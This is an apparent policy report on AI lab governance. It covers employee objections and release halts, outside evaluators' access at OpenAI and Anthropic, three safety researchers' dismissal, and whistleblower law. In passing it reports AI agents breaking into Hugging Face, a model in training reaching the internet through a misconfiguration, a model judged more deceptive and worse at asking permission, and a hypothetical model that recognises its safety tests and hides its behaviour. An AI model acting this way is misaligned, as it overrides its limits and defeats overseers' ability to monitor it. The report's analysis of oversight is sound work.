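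OpenAI's September guidelines list three approvers for training: the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If all three have to agree, each has a veto. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that this power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

Giving more people a veto would stop more dangerous releases but also more safe ones. Suppose each veto holder judges independently and would wrongly block one safe release in 20. Three holders would then block about 14% of safe releases, and ten would block about 40%. If each would also catch a dangerous release half the time, three would catch about 88% and ten would catch nearly all. Real holders read the same reports and share blind spots, so extra vetoes probably do less good and less harm than in this example.

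A company can weaken a veto by choosing an agreeable person to hold it or by moving a difficult one to another job. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in 2024 OpenAI replaced the head of its Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, without a public announcement. The change may have had nothing to do with dissent, but a veto offers little protection if its holder can lose the post for using it.

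The table below matches each power to a body or decision that already exists at the two companies. Most entries are possibilities rather than current rights.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Attached objection** | The safety case for a training run, or the report for a stage review | The Risk Report; internal feedback already goes with it |
| **Answer by a deadline** | The chief executive or the person designated to decide | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
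| **Review outside the project** | The Safety Advisory Group | A reviewer chosen by the board, since the Responsible Scaling Officer helps make the decision |
| **Access to the board** | The Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| **Time and computing power** | Awarded by the advisory group before a model moves to the next stage | Awarded by the reviewer while the Risk Report is a draft |
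| **Short halt** | A hold on the move to the next stage | A hold on the decision by the two executives |
| **Veto** | The Safety and Security Committee can already halt releases | The board and the trust must already approve some decisions beforehand |

### Decisions that internal findings changed in 2026

OpenAI changed its plans several times in 2026 because of what it found inside the company. In one case, it paused internal use of an experimental model. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, the company wrote that it had restored limited access several weeks earlier, but it didn't say who had asked for the pause or whether anyone had opposed it.

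OpenAI gave two reasons for its two-week training pause in August: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI reported that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Its account doesn't mention any objection from staff, so the pause can't be credited to dissent, although employees may well have argued for it in private.

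An automated alert led to the next pause. On 20 September a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

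Staff had a clearer part in OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at asking permission before it acted. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September.

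This is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about dissent, because the researchers were doing their job by reporting the results and we don't know whether any executive wanted to release the model anyway. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The researchers also had tests on which the new model did worse than the old one, whereas in case C the model passed and the researcher has to persuade people that the good results are misleading.

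### Case C from objection to decision

The following illustrative timeline assumes a company that grants every power described above except an employee veto, and it adds invented numbers to case C. The company plans to release its model on Thursday 11 March 2027. The company's limit for a certain kind of dangerous behaviour is 10 in 1,000 test runs, and the model showed that behaviour in two.

| Date | What happens | Days late |
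|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The safety team circulates the draft risk report. | – |
| 3 March | The researcher files a two-page objection, arguing that the model recognised the tests. It proposes 1,000 new runs disguised as ordinary work. | – |
| 4 March | A reviewer from another team finds the argument new and testable, and awards the computing time. | – |
| 11 March | The tests are still running, so a short halt begins. | 0 |
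| 12 March | The results arrive. The model misbehaved in nine of the 1,000 disguised runs. | 1 |
| 15 March | The chief executive answers in writing. The company will release the model, but it will need a user's approval before acting on outside systems. | 4 |
| 17 March | The researcher still disagrees and appeals. The board's safety committee upholds the decision but orders a larger test within a month. | 6 |
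| 18 March | The company releases the model. | 7 |

The final decision comes 14 days after the objection, and the release is seven days late. The process takes ten working days, slightly less than even the US nuclear regulator's shortened target for handling a differing professional opinion.

The researcher loses, but the procedure makes the chief executive decide with the new result in view, and it gets users an extra safeguard. Nine is still under the limit of ten, but with only 1,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 17 in 1,000, so the model may be over the limit. The chief executive and the researcher can both accept these figures and still disagree about whether to go ahead, and the procedure can't settle that disagreement.

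The delay depends mostly on when the researcher sees the evidence. If the same process had started on 24 February, it would have ended on 10 March, and the release would have been on time. If the researcher had objected on 10 March, the release would have been 14 days late. A company that wants fewer last-minute halts should therefore show staff the test results early.

### Costs, mistakes and replies

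A week is a long time for companies that release models every month or so. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in July 2026 that the company's release cycles had become much shorter. Rivals may not wait either. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might warrant a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

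But a seven-day delay is shorter than either of the training pauses OpenAI chose to make in August and September. A company that holds back one model may also still have another to sell. The day after OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of Astra's price, The Standard reported. The pressure to skip a halt will be greatest when a competitor has just released something better, so the company should decide in advance how long a halt lasts and who can end it early.

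A flood of weak or duplicate objections could be a bigger problem than any single delay. If 1% of a company's 2,000 technical staff objected to each release, reviewers would have 20 objections to read. They could combine those that make the same argument and reject those that offer nothing to test. This gives reviewers a lot of power, since they could wrongly reject the one objection that mattered. The company could instead require several colleagues to co-sign each objection, but then a specialist who alone understood a problem might never be heard. Letting an objector appeal a rejection once, to someone else, seems the better compromise.

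Staff could also abuse the ability to call a halt, using it to slow down a rival team or reopen an argument they had already lost. Requiring new evidence or a specific test makes this harder, but it also disadvantages people whose concern is real but difficult to test, such as a worry about what a model might do after a year of wide use. They would still get a written answer, but their objection would not trigger a halt.

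Adding reviewers can also make everyone feel less responsible. An executive may approve a doubtful release because the advisory group has looked at it, while the group assumes that the executive will make the hard choice. The person who makes the decision should therefore also answer the objection. Reviewers should give advice, and only the board should be able to overturn the decision.

The case against giving individual employees a veto is stronger than the case for it. A researcher with an unusual view of the risk could block a model that nearly every equally qualified colleague considered safe, and would not have to answer to anyone for the consequences. Executives can also be wrong, which is a reason to give the final say to a board committee with its own staff rather than to the most worried employee. A halt that expires after a few days gives the employee enough power to get the evidence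 examined. Extending it should require agreement from someone accountable for the result.

People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and later resigned, thinks AI companies need to look beyond specific rules to their culture. He says OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next prevents it from taking enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The advice of 27 June supports Robinson's point, because a right to call a halt achieves nothing when the people watching see no need for one. Formal powers might gradually change a culture by making objections an ordinary part of every release, but the US nuclear regulator has had formal objection procedures for years and some of its staff were still reluctant to use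 them.

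## What staff may tell outside safety evaluators

Outside evaluators can learn a lot from an AI developer's documents and test results, but they need its staff to tell them which tests the team doesn't trust and what nobody wrote down. Some of what staff know is secret for good commercial reasons. Suppose a company redesigns a model so that it writes out less of its reasoning. An evaluator needs to know this because misbehavior will be harder to notice, but competitors would also like to know, since the new design may be what made the model better.

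OpenAI's reporting policy gives staff little help in deciding what they may tell outside safety evaluators, because its list of outside bodies doesn't include them. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them say the company objected to how they had dealt with outside safety organisations.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let the independent evaluator METR investigate their behavior. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

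The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had compiled the data it gave them. On the first two visits, METR had about 285 records of what individual agents did, which OpenAI said it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search method can miss agents that took part in less obvious ways. METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 records from a broader search.

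METR could publish the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some decisions about the text.

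People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the vice president Mia Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, and he communicated with Greenblatt on the company's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In a letter of 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

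### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

Korbak and his colleagues Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had also raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. In 2025, before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a paper, with Wang among the co-authors, arguing that developers should preserve their ability to monitor chains of thought. In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and others had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the second proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt.

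On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. It had other security worries around that time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings there.

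The Wall Street Journal reports that security officers called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the officers suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the Signal messages the researchers had exchanged with him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, on 1 October, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

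### What each researcher says happened

Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that nobody had given him details or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He told The Wall Street Journal that the company had complained of "unsanctioned channels", and both he and Balesni say its leaders cited the disappearing messages. OpenAI may therefore have objected to the app more than to anything Korbak revealed, but it hasn't said so. Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

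Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the researchers' letter, as described in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he was working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep models monitorable and removed sensitive details from what he shared. At least part of this would be easy to check by comparing the proposal he sent to Greenblatt with what OpenAI considers secret.

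Wang's dispute is about an executive's email, which she says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, but it never did, and in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and didn't share its contents. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company didn't have a problem with the access itself. But OpenAI's first public statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, had cited violations of its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

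### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies. They denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring safety auditors into the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its most capable models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outsiders. It also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with those outsiders.

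OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the firings were not about raising safety concerns. They said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They gave no details of the breach because they generally keep individual employment matters private. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without giving details publicly.

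Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated how the three handled information, that some of them used Signal to talk to an outside researcher, and that outside assessment should continue, but they disagree about most other points.

| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidential information** | None of the three shared any with outsiders | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information | Which information OpenAI means, and who spoke to The Information |
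| **Signal** | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | What the deleted messages said, and whether OpenAI had told staff not to use the app |
| **The executive's email** | Wang opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem | What the problem was |
| **The reason for dismissal** | Korbak and Balesni blame their safety work; none of the three got a written explanation | A breach of trust, not safety concerns | What the further breach was |

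All three had been prominent critics inside the company, so their suspicion of a pretext is understandable. But staff who want more outside scrutiny also tend to talk to outsiders more, and investigators honestly trying to find a leak would probably look at them first. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, which suggests the company tolerated public criticism for a time. After The Wall Street Journal published its story, Balesni wrote that part of him wished the explanation were just a badly run investigation by tired, paranoid people. The public evidence isn't strong enough to choose between these explanations.

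Korbak also says former colleagues have become afraid to talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute and is repeating what others told him, so this is weak evidence of how common the fear is. But the fear would be reasonable, because employees who don't know which act led to three colleagues losing their jobs can be safe only by avoiding everything those colleagues did, including work the company had assigned.

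California later sued OpenAI, on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet tested this allegation, and it doesn't help to settle why OpenAI dismissed the three, because it concerns the attack.

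### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI used this as a pretext to fire him after he took concerns about its security to the board. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

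Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act it was dismissing him for. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse, which may partly explain why the company has been vaguer since. Outsiders can examine a specific accusation and decide that it is trivial, but the remaining staff also learn from it what to avoid. In Aschenbrenner's case, much of the argument was about whether one document contained anything confidential, which a neutral reader could probably have judged quickly.

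### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026, two weeks after the dismissals at OpenAI, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

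Employees may not share customer data, privileged attorney-client communications, or details of a model's architecture (its internal design). Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work separately from METR researchers who have other projects with Anthropic.

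METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can only require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two defined in advance. The announcement, as quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), also lets METR publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they cover. In August, by contrast, METR had accepted that OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information.

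So far only METR has these rights. Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator, and those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It admits the comparison isn't perfect, and one important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

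The main advantage for an employee with doubts is that Anthropic lets staff discuss any subject that isn't excluded. A tester could tell METR that a test had been rushed, and wouldn't have to ask a manager first. The researcher in case C, who suspects that a model recognised its safety tests, could explain the reasons for that suspicion without describing how the model was built.

However, the architecture exclusion covers what most worried the three researchers at OpenAI. An Anthropic employee who feared that a new design would hide a model's reasoning would need approval to explain the design to METR. The announced terms also deal mainly with what METR may see and publish, and don't appear to protect an employee who shares an excluded detail by mistake.

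### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk with the researchers and engineers responsible. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

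Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of that promise. Much of the criticism concerns access to staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's published terms allow it to speak with employees whom OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

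Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluators exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and get statements from the company about things they have learned informally.

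According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only with a formal attestation or after establishing the point independently. Some such check is sensible, because a casual remark may be wrong or out of date. Prior approval also helps the employees who get it, because they know they are allowed to talk.

It offers much less to a dissenter who isn't on the list. That person can't approach Apollo without letting OpenAI know, which is what a frightened employee most wants to avoid. If managers also choose the list, they can leave out the people most likely to disagree with them.

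Private interviews would help protect staff if the evaluator, rather than the company, chose whom to see. It could pick 30 people at random from the teams that worked on a model and speak to each without a manager present. Managers might find out who had been interviewed, but being picked would reveal nothing about a person's views. The evaluator could then look for documents that confirmed what it had heard and publish the finding without naming a source. In a small team, managers might still guess who had raised an unusual concern.

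### What rules for contact with evaluators need to settle

More staff will soon be in this position, because Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluations. The disputed facts at OpenAI are a useful test of what the rules should cover.

**Approved contacts.** Each approval should state the purpose of the contact and when it ends, because an outside evaluator may have several roles. Greenblatt was METR's contractor on the Hugging Face investigation, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and the author of a proposal about how the whole industry should design its models. Korbak had to talk to him about the investigation, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal. A list of approved names would not have shown what each could discuss with Greenblatt. If the approvals had stated a purpose and an end, Korbak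 and Balesni could have shown that they stayed within them, or OpenAI could have shown where they went beyond them.

**Approved channels** are harder, because Slack and Signal both have drawbacks. OpenAI controls its own Slack, so an employee who thinks managers are hiding something from METR is unlikely to write it there. Disappearing Signal messages are more private, but their deletion destroys evidence that might have cleared Korbak and Balesni or proved OpenAI right. The evaluator could instead run a channel that keeps all messages but doesn't show them to the developer. In a leak investigation, a neutral person could read the relevant messages and report only whether they contained protected information. The rules should also state when security staff may ask to examine a personal phone, since it could hold messages to a lawyer or a regulator.

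**Excluded subjects** need narrow definitions. If a company excludes everything about architecture, evaluators may not learn of a change that makes their monitoring tests useless. A better rule would let staff describe a design's effect on safety and require approval only for explaining how it works. An employee could then tell METR that the next model will write out much less of its reasoning. Even that can be commercially sensitive, as the reaction to The Information's story about Astra shows, so evaluators would have to promise to keep it confidential. METR's team at Anthropic already works under binding agreements.

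Employees will still be unsure about some cases, so the rules should name someone to decide them. That person should not manage the project involved and should answer in writing within a couple of working days. Balesni says he asked for authorisation and got it. If OpenAI thinks he went too far, a written answer attached to the exact version of the proposal he wanted to send would have shown who was right. The company should not punish anyone who follows such an answer, even if it later regrets giving it.

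A company should also give written reasons for a dismissal. OpenAI's wish to keep employment matters private justifies not publishing them, but it doesn't justify withholding them from the person dismissed. The reasons should state the rule, the act and the date. In Korbak's case, they would have distinguished between using an unapproved app, deleting messages and revealing a secret, which deserve very different penalties. If a detail would help a leaker or expose a source, the company could show it only to an independent reviewer.

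That reviewer should examine the case before the dismissal, and should have had no part in the investigation or the earlier argument over METR's access. A member of the board's safety committee or an outside lawyer could do this. The reviewer would check that staff had known about the rule, and ask whether the company would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had never criticised it. If other employees used disappearing messages for work and kept their jobs, for example, using Signal would be a poor reason to dismiss these three.

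If OpenAI objects to leaving a suspected leaker in place while someone reviews the file, it could suspend the employee's access to its systems on the first day and keep paying them until the review ends. OpenAI dismissed the three about a week after examining the phones, so a review of similar length would not have been a great burden.

These rules might not have saved anyone's job. If OpenAI has strong unpublished evidence of misconduct, a reviewer would probably have approved the dismissals. The three would at least have known the case against them, and the reviewer could have told the remaining staff whether contact with METR contributed to the dismissals. Wang would have benefited only from the written reasons and the review, since no rule about evaluators covers an executive's email.

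## Legal protection for AI staff who report risks

A developer can rewrite its reporting policy at any time, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in early 2026. A whistleblower law stays in force regardless of company policy, and it lets a dismissed employee take the case to an independent judge. But each of these laws protects only certain people, and only when they report specified subjects to specified recipients. An engineer who is right about a danger can still have no claim if they report it to the wrong person.

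### How a protection statute works

Suppose the engineer in case A reports the skipped test to a state agency, and the company dismisses them a month later. For the report to be a protected disclosure, the law must cover the engineer, and many laws leave out contractors. The engineer usually doesn't have to be right, but does need reasonable grounds for believing what they report. The report's subject and recipient must also be among those the law lists. If the report meets all these conditions, the employer may not retaliate against the engineer for it.

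Motive is hard to prove because companies seldom write down that they are firing someone for a complaint. Many whistleblower laws therefore divide the burden of proof. The employee has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the decision. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have made the same decision without the report.

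The divided burden of proof would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, because the researchers' safety warnings and their handling of sensitive information could both have contributed. OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed the researchers for how they handled information even if they had never raised a safety concern. But the researchers would first need a protected disclosure. Their warnings to managers would probably be a stronger basis for one than their contact with METR, since few laws protect a conversation with a private evaluator.

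An employee who wins a retaliation case can usually get their job back, with lost pay and damages. A case may take years, so some laws also let a court order the employer to undo the punishment before the case is decided.

### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research group LawAI, identified only OpenAI and xAI as covered developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. Companies often keep their computing figures private, so the law may have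 covered more developers, and some employees may not know whether it applies to their employer.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its labour code, protects employees in any industry who report a suspected breach of law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it. SB 53 makes this older law much more useful to AI staff because it turns some of the companies' promises into legal duties. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The engineer in case A could therefore be reporting a violation of state law, not just a breach of company policy as before.

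SB 53 also protects staff who report a danger that breaks no law, but only if they are "covered employees". The definition FindLaw reproduces limits this term to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could be read broadly to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly to include only part of the safety team. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger may not be covered.

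Contractors get no protection under either law, although developers often hire them to test models. According to a California Assembly analysis, later amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* said the provisions had been "winnowed down to only certain people".

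The danger must also be large. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
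- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage under the definition, which also excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, however much harm they do. LawAI also points out that a model might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents without meeting the definition. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so a court wouldn't require proof that more than 50 people would die. But employees have to guess beforehand whether a court would find their belief reasonable, and those who are unsure may keep quiet.

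The researcher in case C might have a better argument than it first appears. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. If the model in case C recognised ordinary safety tests and hid what it would otherwise do, that might count as an incident. The company would then have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Not doing so would break the law, and any employee could report that violation. However, the researcher only suspects that the model did this.

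### Whom staff in California can tell

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. This list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, and according to LawAI, a member of Congress may not count as a "federal authority".

Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" that lets covered employees report anonymously. The developer must update the person who reported every month on the investigation and what the company has done. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report, at least once a quarter.

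An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore have no claim under this part of the law if managers worked out who they were and retaliated. The law doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters, and in January OpenAI removed its own ban on doing so.

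SB 53 is stronger once retaliation has happened. It divides the burden of proof in the employee's favour and lets courts award legal fees. A judge must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the case will frighten other staff, and can't suspend the order just because the employer appeals. The official penalty for retaliation is a much weaker deterrent, at up to $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

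The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. This could matter to staff who work on military or intelligence projects.

### What is known about its use

Outsiders can't easily find out whether employees have used SB 53, because it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must give legislators and the governor anonymised totals every year, which should be the first official figures.

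The best-known public dispute over compliance came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, rather than an employee. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group pointed out that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. It usually takes an insider to know that a published assessment is false, though outsiders can notice when one is missing.

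The Los Angeles Times reported that California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, not of retaliating against staff.

A former xAI engineer has brought a retaliation claim in a California court. He says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the chatbot Grok, including its safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. SB 53 would protect him only if some of those warnings concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. A complaint about unlawful discrimination would fall under the general law.

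According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. Restoring protection for contractors would be an obvious improvement.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk systems, but did not propose changing Article 87.

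The directive covers far more people than SB 53. Contractors, volunteers, trainees, shareholders, former staff and job applicants can qualify if they learned of the breach through work, and so can colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it. Once claimants show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify its actions.

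People can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange encrypted messages with the office. Until August 2026, however, reporting a breach of the AI Act through the tool did not in itself give them legal protection.

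The directive still generally requires a breach, although its definition includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without openly violating it. That could help the researcher in case C. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the researcher could argue that a release based on unreliable tests defeats the purpose of that duty. A company that ran every test and considered the results would have a good reply. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is slightly broader. It counts not punishing staff who tell authorities about systemic risks as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but a dismissed researcher couldn't sue on that basis alone.

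The directive's protection also depends on where staff work. It applies through each member state's employment law, so it protects a researcher in Dublin or Paris much better than one in San Francisco. The researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but, if fired for it, probably can't use European law to get their job back.

### US securities rules

Federal securities law is a useful model for handling agreements that silence staff. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies, and a 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements was based on it.

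The SEC can act against such an agreement before it has silenced anyone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the agency brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. The paper also cites a March 2026 report by Congress's audit office, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when courts wouldn't enforce them, because employees don't know they're unenforceable.

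The rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would help the employee in case B if the false account of monitoring had also misled investors, but it offers little to someone whose only concern is that a model is dangerous. It doesn't give a dismissed employee a claim for retaliation. A separate part of the Dodd-Frank Act does, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this part protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells a manager first and loses their job before contacting the agency has to rely on another law.

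### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

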